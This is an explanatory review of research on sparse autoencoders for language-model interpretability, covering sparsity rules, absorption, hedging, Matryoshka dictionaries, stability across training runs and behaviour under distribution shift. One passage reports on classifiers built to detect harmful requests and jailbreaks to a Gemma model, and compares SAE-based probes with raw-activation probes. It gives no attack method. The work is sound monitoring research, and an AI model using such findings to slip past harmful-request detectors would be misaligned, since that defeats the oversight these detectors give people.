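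In the two public cross-layer transcoders, latents that wrote more to later layers tended to look less like neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but a feature that several layers build together might not look like a single neuron either. Ameisen and colleagues used a more direct check, pushing the original model's activations along latents' directions. The resulting changes in other latents and in the output agreed with their circuits, with some exceptions.

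## Do the sparsity rule and the shape of the dictionary matter?

The sparsity rule and the shape of the dictionary both matter, because an SAE can often lower its loss by learning the wrong latents. An L1 penalty makes latent activations too small, which newer sparsity rules fix. Limiting the number of latents encourages the SAE to merge concepts. Nested dictionaries reduce one kind of merging but can worsen another. Training the same SAE twice from different random weights shows whether its latents depend on those weights, but both runs can still find latents that the model doesn't use.

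### How L1 shrinks latents

Suppose a single latent represents a feature whose true value is $g$ whenever it is active. If the latent's value is $a$, the loss on those tokens is

$$(g - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

which is lowest at $a = g - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the latent is always 0.1 too small. A feature with a value of 2 loses 5%, one with a value of 0.2 loses half, and one below 0.1 disappears. How often the feature is active makes no difference, because the loss on all other tokens is zero.

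*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post from early 2024, measured shrinkage in Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the SAE's output was on average less than 90% as long as the original activation. The SAEs also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Multiplying each latent by its own learned factor removed 16% of this increase, and retraining the decoder without the penalty removed 24%. Among latents of similar strength, those that activated more often needed more correction, so the calculation above is incomplete.

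### Rules that avoid shrinkage

An ordinary encoder determines both whether a latent is active and how large it is. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) separated these steps in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In a Gated SAE, a gate switches each latent on or off, a separate calculation sets its value, and the L1 penalty applies only to the gate. This removed the shrinkage, and Gated SAEs also needed only half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for similar fidelity, even though the L1 SAEs had dictionaries 50% larger to equalise the compute.

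That saving is about as large as the one Braun and colleagues reported for end-to-end training over L1 SAEs. The models and tests differ, but the similarity makes it more plausible that part of their gain came from correcting shrinkage.

JumpReLU sets values below a latent's threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.4 becomes 0 and a value of 2 stays at 2. An ordinary ReLU can turn the 0.4 into 0 only by subtracting at least 0.4 from every value, which would also shrink the 2. A Gated SAE whose gate and value calculations use the same directions is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE.

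TopK also avoids shrinkage, but it gives every token the same number of latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the largest values across a batch. Suppose one token's largest values are 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, and another's are 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps 3.0, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.2, while BatchTopK keeps 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens. BatchTopK consistently reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

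The sparsity rule can also be learned. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed activation function of existing SAEs with a trainable one that has 20 parameters, then fine-tuned the whole SAE. Reconstruction improved at the same L0, but a better activation function doesn't stop an SAE from merging concepts.

### Absorption

In absorption, a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because another latent handled that name.

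To see why, let "female" and "Lily" be perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$ of length 1, so the activation for "Lily" is $p + c$. The correct code uses two latents with values of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and value $\sqrt{2}$ gives the same output with a penalty of about 1.41. The "female" latent can then use $p - c$ as its encoder direction, which gives 1 for other female words and 0 for "Lily". Reconstruction is still perfect, and "Lily" activates one latent instead of two.

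Absorption can mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the model uses gender to choose a pronoun. Removing the "female" latent would have no effect in a story about Lily, even if the model relies on the "female" direction there.

### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but an SAE with too few latents mixes a feature it has no latent for into the latent of a correlated feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

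In one example, an SAE has a single latent to represent two perpendicular features of size 1. The first is active alone on 30% of inputs, both are active on 10%, and the second is never active alone. If the latent points along the first feature, the average squared error is 0.100. The best direction, about (0.96, 0.29), mixes in some of the second feature and lowers the error to 0.070. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the second feature appears only when the latent is already active. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one gains a negative component of the other.

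Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing to train them. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new latents represent. They did, especially in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and some hedging remained even with 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in those links.

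### The wrong number of active latents

The mixing that *Sparse but Wrong* found at a low L0 happens even when the dictionary has room for every feature. One of its toy models had five features, with two active on average. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2. The latents for the other four features all picked up some of the first feature.

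In a larger model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, mixing features lowered the squared error from 4.88 to 2.73 at an L0 of 5. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct. Starting too high and coming down was safer, because SAEs that started too low did not fully recover when L0 later rose to 11.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. In the toy models, dictionary directions overlapped least at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. An SAE can score well on probing by capturing information that the model doesn't use, so 200 is only a rough guide.

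If this is right, some comparisons that favour sparser SAEs should be rechecked. An SAE that needs fewer active latents for the same loss increase is usually considered better, but a very sparse SAE may need fewer because it merges features. The proof in *Sparse but Wrong* is for squared error, so it doesn't show whether end-to-end SAEs have the same problem.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant to prevent absorption. The first few latents form a small dictionary, which sits inside a larger one, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it:

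$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used five dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "female" latent but not the "Lily" one. On the word "Lily", this dictionary outputs $p$ if the "female" latent fires, for a squared error of 1, and zero if it doesn't, for a squared error of 2. Absorption now increases this dictionary's error, which makes the general latent less likely to develop exceptions.

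The table compares Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. At higher L0 values, the two types raised the model's loss by about the same amount. Most of their scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while the scores of other designs often fell.

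The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption is convincing for the concept tested, a word's first letter. They also did much better on SCR and TPP, but Chanin's audit found those tests unreliable. In the sparse transformer with known neurons, they matched the neurons less well than BatchTopK SAEs did. Those neurons may not form a hierarchy of general and specific concepts, in which case nesting would impose a structure that the model lacks.

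Nesting also makes hedging worse because the inner dictionaries are small. In the "Lily" example, the smallest dictionary can reduce its error further by mixing some of the "Lily" direction into the "female" latent. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Hedging and absorption push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions, so the two effects can cancel out with the right weights.

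On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs did well when each dictionary had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which gave the smallest of five a weight of 0.32. They scored higher on sparse probing than ordinary SAEs or standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low. The best weights probably differ between features, so one setting is unlikely to fix every latent.

### Do two runs find the same latents?

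Training the same SAE from different random seeds often produces mostly different latents. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose in which only 30% of latents recurred between two runs on Llama 3 8B. If latents are real parts of a model's computation, many of them should recur across seeds.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and the same codes, ignoring the order and sign of the latents. A stable dictionary isn't enough, because two SAEs with the same dictionary can encode an activation differently. Suppose both have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). One could encode the activation (1, 0.5) with values of 1 and 0.5 on the first two directions, and the other with 0.5 on the first and 0.71 on the third. Both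 codes use two active latents and reconstruct the activation to within rounding, but they decompose it into different sets of features.

Nelson and colleagues made three cumulative changes to TopK SAEs. They allowed latents to be negative, penalised overlap between directions that tend to be active together, and let the encoder refine its code over five steps. The table shows the results on Pythia-160M. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched directions from different runs, and code overlap is the share of active latents that two runs have in common.

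| SAE | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Reconstruction error | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 | 3.974 |
| With negative values | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 | 4.004 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 | 4.003 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 | 3.906 |

The SAE with the most stable dictionary had the highest model loss, by a small margin, and the SAE with the least stable dictionary had the lowest. On artificial data with independent random features, the five-step encoder made the dictionaries almost identical. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training failed to find the best solution on real activations. The five-step encoder's lower error also supports the idea that an ordinary SAE's single matrix multiplication is too weak to find the best code.

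Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead tied each latent's encoder direction $e$ to its decoder direction $d$. With one latent and no biases, perfect reconstruction of a single activation requires $e \cdot d = 1$. They enforce this for every latent by training a free vector $a$ and setting

$$e = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$$

For example, if $a$ = (0.5, 0.8) and $d$ = (1, 0), then $e$ = (1, 0.8).

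This reduced dead latents from about 20% to almost none in ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. It also improved recovered loss and made dictionaries from different seeds more similar. A small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights is a simpler change that may also help. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that it increased sharing across seeds in Pythia-70M and roughly doubled the success rate of steering.

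Stability results also depend on how the runs start. Brzozowski and Chung report that an earlier method, Archetypal SAEs, appeared stable only because its runs started with the same directions.

### Very large activations

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan found that in several models, the latents that matter most to the model's output recur less reliably across runs than other latents. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that of a latent from another run. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents were not shared, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

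The cause is the dominant direction that massive activations create. Suppose an activation is (10, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0) and a value of 10 can reconstruct it. Two latents with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and values of 6.25 each can also reconstruct it, because their second coordinates cancel. Many other pairs would work equally well, so each run may find a different one.

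Removing one latent of the pair also looks very harmful because it leaves an unwanted value of 3.75 or −3.75 in the second coordinate. In four models, removing only the part of a top latent that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage. These latents seem important partly because they cancel errors from other latents.

TopK has no reason to prefer the single latent, but an L1 penalty does, because the pair's values add up to 12.5 instead of 10. The percentage of the top 50 latents that were shared depended strongly on the sparsity rule:

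| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |

The penalty that causes shrinkage also makes the top latents reproducible. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on latent values raised sharing from 11% to 98% in Gated SAEs and from 6.4% to 94.9% in TopK SAEs. In the TopK SAEs, L0 and reconstruction error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%.

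Subtracting the dominant direction before training also worked, raising sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. For an existing SAE, researchers can exclude from the ranking any latents that point even slightly along this direction. Neither method stabilises the rest of the dictionary, where sharing stayed between 44% and 68%.

### What stability can and can't show

If a latent appears in only one training run, an explanation of the model that relies on it may be an artifact of the random seed. The latent could still represent a real feature, because two dictionaries too small to hold all the features may each find different ones. Instability across runs is therefore a reason for caution, and it was one sign that SAEs trained only on KL divergence were not finding a unique set of features.

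Stability is weaker evidence, because every run may make the same mistake. In the hedging example, (0.96, 0.29) is the single best direction, so successful runs should all find it, even though it mixes two features. *Sparse but Wrong* proves that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary wherever it starts. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of highest variance, gives the same answer every time, whether or not the model uses those directions.

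The threshold for sharing is also lenient. A latent that mixes two perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, so it would count as a match for a latent that represents only one.

Delisle and Tan's penalty improved stability without removing the latents that caused concern. After they added it to the TopK SAEs, the number of latents pointing partly along the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307 per run. These latents still made up 73% of the top 50, but now most of them recurred.

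Across whole dictionaries, a latent's recurrence is only weakly correlated with its effect on the model. The rank correlation was between 0.11 and 0.19 in all ten models that Delisle and Tan studied. So even if a new method makes latents more stable, for example by training on text the model wrote itself, we still need separate evidence that the model uses them.

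## What happens to a trained SAE when its inputs change?

An SAE usually reconstructs activations less accurately on text unlike its training data, and its latents can stop matching their labels. It is harder to tell whether the SAE has become unfaithful, because the language model may also behave differently on unfamiliar text.

### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Distribution shift here means a difference between the inputs an SAE was trained on and the inputs it is used on. Many papers call the new inputs "out of distribution", but others, such as *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), use the phrase for inputs unlike the language model's training data. That paper also separates covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from semantic shift, in which the correct labels for the same inputs change.

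An SAE can fail on inputs that its model handles normally. A 2024 test took a set of public SAEs for GPT-2 small, trained on 128-token web passages, and ran them on longer passages from the same collection. Their reconstruction error and L0 rose sharply after about position 128, and so did the model's loss with an SAE inserted. The SAEs for early layers did worst. GPT-2 can handle 1,024 tokens, so the failure came from the SAEs.

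To study inputs that are new to the model, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small transformer on children's stories without typos. They then put a typo in some of the words. When every word had one, a passage activated nearly 30% more latents in layer 6 than the clean version did. They combined this effect with reconstruction error in a single score for how unusual an input is:

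$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the SAE's median error on its training data, and $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples that activate latent $i$. A latent with a value of 2 adds about 9.2 to the score if 1% of training examples activate it, and nothing if half of them do.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model infers spurious concepts from unfamiliar text. This is possible, but they trained the SAE on the same clean stories, so the typos were new to the SAE as well. It may have needed more latents to describe the unfamiliar activations. Training a second SAE for the same model on stories with typos would help distinguish between the two explanations.

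Typos in 5% of the words in MMLU questions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more latents became active as the typos increased. Llama's training data almost certainly included many typos, so these questions are not clearly outside that data.

### Three kinds of failure

New inputs can make an SAE worse in three ways. Its reconstructions can become less accurate, so that $\hat{x}$ is further from $x$ or inserting the SAE changes the model's loss more. Its latents can stop matching their labels, either by staying off when the labeled concept is present or by becoming active for something else. Removing or amplifying a latent can also affect the output differently than it did on familiar text.

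Lim and colleagues measured reconstruction and causal effect on three kinds of text, using TopK SAEs they had not adapted to any of the three. Comprehensiveness, the ablation score described earlier, measures how much of the SAE's effect on a token depends on its top 32 latents.

| Text | GPT-2 small: change in loss | GPT-2 small: comprehensiveness | Pythia-1.4B: change in loss | Pythia-1.4B: comprehensiveness |
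|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent web pages | 0.019 | 0.796 | 0.022 | 1.536 |
| Financial filings | 0.009 | 0.667 | 0.017 | 1.690 |
| Prompts that induce hallucinations | 0.041 | 1.134 | 0.025 | 1.425 |

Financial filings had the smallest change in loss for both models, but their comprehensiveness was the lowest of the three for GPT-2 and the highest for Pythia. The two measures are therefore inconsistent here too. The comparison doesn't include scores for the same SAEs on ordinary text, so we can't tell how much of the damage the shift caused.

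Lim and colleagues examined three latents in an unadapted transcoder on a GPT-2 prompt whose correct next word was "American". The latents favoured unrelated words over nationalities, with a total score of −0.55. Adjusting only the output directions raised the score to 1.39, although the same latents were active at the same strengths. A researcher who checked only when these latents were active would have missed the problem. This is a single prompt, and the score estimates only direct effects on the output.

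The choice of training text also affects how well an SAE works on new text. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), SAEs trained on text the model had generated performed more consistently across datasets than SAEs trained on web pages.

### Do classifiers built on latents generalise?

If latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier that reads a few of them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, and so should work better on new kinds of examples than a classifier that reads raw activations. Researchers have tested this prediction several times, and the results for SAEs have mostly been disappointing.

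In these tests, "out of distribution" usually means unlike the classifier's training examples. The SAE and the language model may both have been trained on similar text.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested eight such shifts on Gemma 2 9B. Three translated the prompts into another language, three changed names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder questions about grammar and logic. Logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than a classifier built on latents from a Gemma Scope SAE.

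They considered whether the drop occurred because the classifier relied on latents that matched the training examples by accident, or because it relied on relevant latents that didn't respond properly to the new examples. To test the first explanation, they asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the most relevant. This improved AUC, the area under the ROC curve, by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but on a third, all eight latents seemed necessary. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift.

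The second explanation fits a latent for the phrase "living room". Its AUC was 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active in English and inactive in French. The obvious label, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad. The latent could still be faithful to the model, which may represent the English phrase separately from the general concept.

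Better reconstruction may not fix such problems. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. They compared eight SAE designs on unshifted data and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in the newer ones.

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the classifiers on prompts from datasets not used in training, with different jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's safety training). A linear classifier on raw activations scored an AUC of 0.999 on these prompts. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE latents did almost perfectly on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones.

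They also trained linear classifiers on the SAE's full reconstruction, so the classifiers were no longer limited to a few latents. These performed worse than classifiers trained on raw activations, by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, about 27 times as much. The reconstruction kept enough information to separate the familiar examples but lost some of the information needed to generalise. An SAE can therefore score well on a standard test set and still be missing information that matters elsewhere.

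The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to clean up the training data for both methods. One latent responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without this correction, the linear classifier might have learned to rely on question marks and generalised less well.

They are also unsure whether even a perfect SAE would win this test. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case any classifier limited to a few latents will have trouble detecting it. Latents can also accurately represent accidental patterns, and a sparse classifier may rely on those latents. These results are therefore good evidence against using current SAEs for this kind of detection, but weaker evidence that the latents describe the model inaccurately.

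### More encouraging results

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* that SAE latents generalise better than raw embeddings, but their results are mixed. They trained SAEs and linear classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, then tested them on other images with the same labels. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the SAE added or removed for three image models.

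| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| New photographs | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Deliberately difficult photographs | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Art, cartoons and sculptures | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

The SAE helped in only 5 of the 12 comparisons on shifted images. Even with DINOv2, it helped on three of the four shifted sets, but the large loss on the fourth, art and cartoons, outweighed the gains on average. Olson and colleagues suggest that ResNet did worse because it had learned only from ImageNet, which made its representations less general. If so, the shifted images were new to the image model as well as to the SAE and the classifier.

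These classifiers used the whole SAE code, which had eight times as many entries as the raw embedding. The extra inputs alone probably don't explain the gains, because SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the raw embeddings. But the SAEs were trained on the same photographs as the classifiers, which may have made the task easier. The language SAEs were trained on general text, and their classifiers could use only a few latents, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

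SAE latents also remained useful in one test of changed inputs to language models. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained detectors to label the topic of every token, using SAE latents from two Gemma 3 models. The training conversations came from another language model, but the detectors also worked on text that the Gemma models generated. Inserting unrelated remarks, removing topics or reordering sections lowered the detectors' score by at most 5 points out of 100. Detectors that used raw activations had to be several times larger to do as well.

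This is a milder shift than a new language or a new jailbreak, because the seven business topics stayed the same and a language model computes its activations the same way whether it reads a passage or writes it. The result shows that latents can be useful on text from a new source when the subjects are familiar, but it gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### A geometric account

Lim and colleagues propose a general explanation for why SAEs get worse. New text changes which directions carry most of the energy in the activations, while the dictionary still favours the old ones. The energy along a direction is the average squared size of the activations along it. The matrix

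$$M = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$$

contains this information for every direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions with energies $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$.

They take the $r$ directions with the most energy on the new text and compare the space these span with the $r$-dimensional space that the dictionary covers most strongly. Let $\Pi_{\mathrm{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\mathrm{dict}}$ be the matrices that project an activation onto these two spaces. The distance between the spaces, which they call the faithfulness gap, is

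$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\mathrm{new}} - \Pi_{\mathrm{dict}} \rVert_F$$

or the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries. It is zero if the spaces are the same.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, with an energy of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. With $r = 1$, the best single direction is the first axis, and using it loses an energy of 1. New text then rotates the whole pattern by 30 degrees. The distance between the old direction and the new best one is

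$$\Delta = \sqrt{2 \sin^2 30^\circ} \approx 0.71$$

The new best direction would still lose only 1. The old direction now loses everything along the second axis, which is 9 × sin² 30° + 1 × cos² 30° = 2.25 + 0.75 = 3. Keeping the old direction therefore adds 2 to the loss.

In general, Lim and colleagues prove that the excess loss lies between two multiples of the squared distance:

$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

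Energies here are measured on the new text. Because both spaces have $r$ dimensions, the dictionary covers a share of the low-energy directions equal to the share of high-energy directions it misses. This share totals $\Delta^2/2$, and each unit of it reduces the energy the dictionary captures by at least the energy difference between the weakest direction that belongs in the space and the strongest one that doesn't, and by at most the difference between the strongest and weakest directions overall. In the example, both differences are 8 and $\Delta^2/2$ is 0.25, so the lower and upper limits on the total reduction are both 2.

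Another bound connects the distance to the change in the activations. If the dictionary matched the high-energy directions of the old text, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\mathrm{old}}}\,\lVert M_{\mathrm{new}} - M_{\mathrm{old}} \rVert_F$$

where $\gamma_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the difference between the $r$-th and next energies on the old text. In the example, this gives an upper limit of 1.41, twice the true distance. If the energies fall off smoothly, $\gamma_{\mathrm{old}}$ is small and the limit can be too high to be useful.

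An experiment with a small artificial network supports the account. As Lim and colleagues rotated and rescaled the inputs, the distance and the SAE's reconstruction error increased together.

The account is harder to apply to real SAEs, because they have many more latents than the activation has coordinates (32 times as many in the language-model experiments). If the SAE in the small example also had a latent along the second axis, its dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly after any rotation, provided both latents could take negative values. The excess loss measures how well a fixed set of $r$ directions covers the new activations, which is different from the SAE's reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues accept this, and their bound on the change in the model's loss includes a separate term for the difference.

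They also describe the high-energy directions as the ones the model actively uses, although the definition doesn't involve the model's later layers. A high-energy direction may have little effect on the output, as in the earlier example with variances of 9 and 1. Rotating the dictionary towards such a direction could improve reconstruction and still leave out information that the output depends on.

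One of their own tests shows that the distance alone doesn't determine causal effect. For a GPT-2 transcoder on prompts that induce hallucinations, rotating the dictionary reduced the distance from 7.63 to 0, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting the dictionary to the new activations without rotating it first left a distance of 5.88 but raised comprehensiveness to 0.85. The account helps explain lost reconstruction accuracy, but it doesn't predict whether ablating a transcoder's latents will have the expected effect.

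### New combinations of familiar concepts

An SAE may also fail when every concept in an input appeared in its training text but the combination did not. Suppose that in the training text, concept A always appears with concept B, B sometimes appears with concept C, and A never appears with C. The SAE can then use one latent for A and B together.

Let the three concepts be perpendicular directions of length 1. The training activations are then (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and an SAE with one latent for each pair reconstructs both perfectly with an L0 of 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each concept would need two active latents, so sparsity favours the wrong dictionary. When A and C appear together, the activation is (1, 0, 1). The closest reconstruction from the two pair latents is (0.33, 0.67, 0.33), which has a squared error of 1.33, compared with the activation's squared length of 2. The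 largest component of this reconstruction is concept B, which is absent from the input.

No encoder can fix this, because the dictionary lacks the necessary directions. But a poor encoder can cause a similar failure even if the dictionary is correct. Unlike FISTA, an older method that searches for each code separately, an SAE encoder computes codes in a single step using weights fitted to the training data, so it may handle unfamiliar combinations badly.

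In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested which part is responsible. They created artificial data with known concepts and withheld some combinations of concepts from training. Each concept's strength varied independently, which makes merging two concepts less beneficial than in the example above. They then trained a classifier on each method's codes to predict whether one concept was strongly active, and tested it on the withheld combinations.

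FISTA reached an accuracy of about 97% with the true dictionary, so the codes contained enough information to handle new combinations. Replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary brought no meaningful improvement. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore mainly blame the dictionary, whose directions were often far from the true ones, although they found that the encoders were also imperfect. Similarly, Engels and colleagues found that a more thorough search for the best code on real activations barely reduced the part of the error that was hard to predict.

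More training data did not solve the problem for SAEs. In a test with 100 concepts, an older method that alternates between FISTA and updating the dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly from 1,000 examples, while SAEs remained much less accurate. With up to 500 concepts, the older method was also more accurate on new combinations of concepts than a linear classifier on raw activations (92% compared with 83%). But it failed with thousands of concepts, where its dictionary was about as poor as an SAE's.

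Nobody has shown that this is why SAEs fail on real text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. Their test on Gemma 2 2B used ordinary classification datasets without a shift. The older method averaged 95.8%, against 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for raw activations. The near-perfect linear classifier for harmful requests suggests that raw activations can generalise better in real models than in this artificial data, at least for some concepts.

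### Would training on outputs help?

There seems to be no published test of end-to-end or KL-fine-tuned SAEs under distribution shift. Karvonen compared them on general text and on SAEBench, but those comparisons don't show whether a smaller increase in loss carries over to unfamiliar text.

In theory, SAEs trained only on KL divergence are likely to be fragile, because their loss constrains the model's outputs only on training inputs. They can discard anything that doesn't affect those outputs, and new text may cause the model to use the discarded information. Local training also uses only training inputs, but it penalises every missing part of an activation, whether or not the model uses that part on that input.

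In the invented "erosion" example, the SAE dropped the coordinate for "river" and sent the finished result straight to the output. Suppose the model also has a later neuron that makes "boat" more likely when a travel guide mentions a river. If the training text contains no travel guides, this neuron never fires, so the KL divergence is still zero. In a travel guide, the original model would predict "boat" more strongly, but the model with the SAE could not, because the river coordinate is gone. On every training passage about a river, a local SAE would have been penalised for dropping that coordinate.

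The failure could also be abrupt. Lee and Heimersheim found that the errors of end-to-end SAEs had little effect in GPT-2 until the errors exceeded a certain length. If unfamiliar text makes the errors longer, it could push them past that length.

These are inferences, and the opposite could also happen. An end-to-end SAE may spend fewer latents on patterns that are common in its training text but unimportant to the model, which could leave more latents for features that matter across many kinds of text. Karvonen's fine-tune should also be less prone to the "boat" problem, because its loss still includes squared error. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of the same SAE equal extra training, one with a KL term in the loss and one without, and comparing how much the KL divergence rises on unfamiliar text.

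## Which data and adaptation methods help when inputs change?

Training an SAE on the new kind of text usually improves how well it reconstructs that text, but can badly damage its reconstructions of everything else. Adding a small second SAE avoids most of that damage. Adjusting only the decoder takes far less compute, and it scored best when Lim and colleagues compared several remedies in May 2026. However, part of its gain appears even when the inputs haven't changed. For all of these methods, there is much better evidence about reconstruction than about whether the adapted latents match what the model uses.

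### Training on the model's own text

*FaithfulSAE* proposes training an SAE on text that the language model writes itself, because web text may contain material the model never learned to handle. An SAE trained on web text might therefore learn latents that describe the text rather than the model. The researchers had each model generate text from only the marker that opens a document, collecting about 100 million tokens for most models.

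A "fake feature" is a latent that activates on more than 10% of the tokens in random token sequences. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer fake features than SAEs trained on either The Pile or FineWeb, two web-based collections. The exceptions were two Pythia models. The researchers think this is because Pythia was trained on The Pile, so web text was already similar to its training data.

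The differences are small. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.42% of latents were fake with the model's own text, compared with 0.53% and 0.55% with the web collections. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that is about 68 instead of 88 or 90. The definition of a fake latent is also questionable. It would include a latent that responds to incoherent text, even if the model uses that latent to recognise such text. It would also miss a latent that misrepresents the model on ordinary text but stays off on random tokens.

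For Pythia, which had not learned to follow instructions, training on the model's own text made latents more reproducible across seeds than training on instructions and answers. In Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents recurred, compared with 13–22% for three instruction datasets. Text written by the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23%. But web text usually gave more agreement between seeds than the model's own text. The Pile did so in all five models tested, and FineWeb in four.

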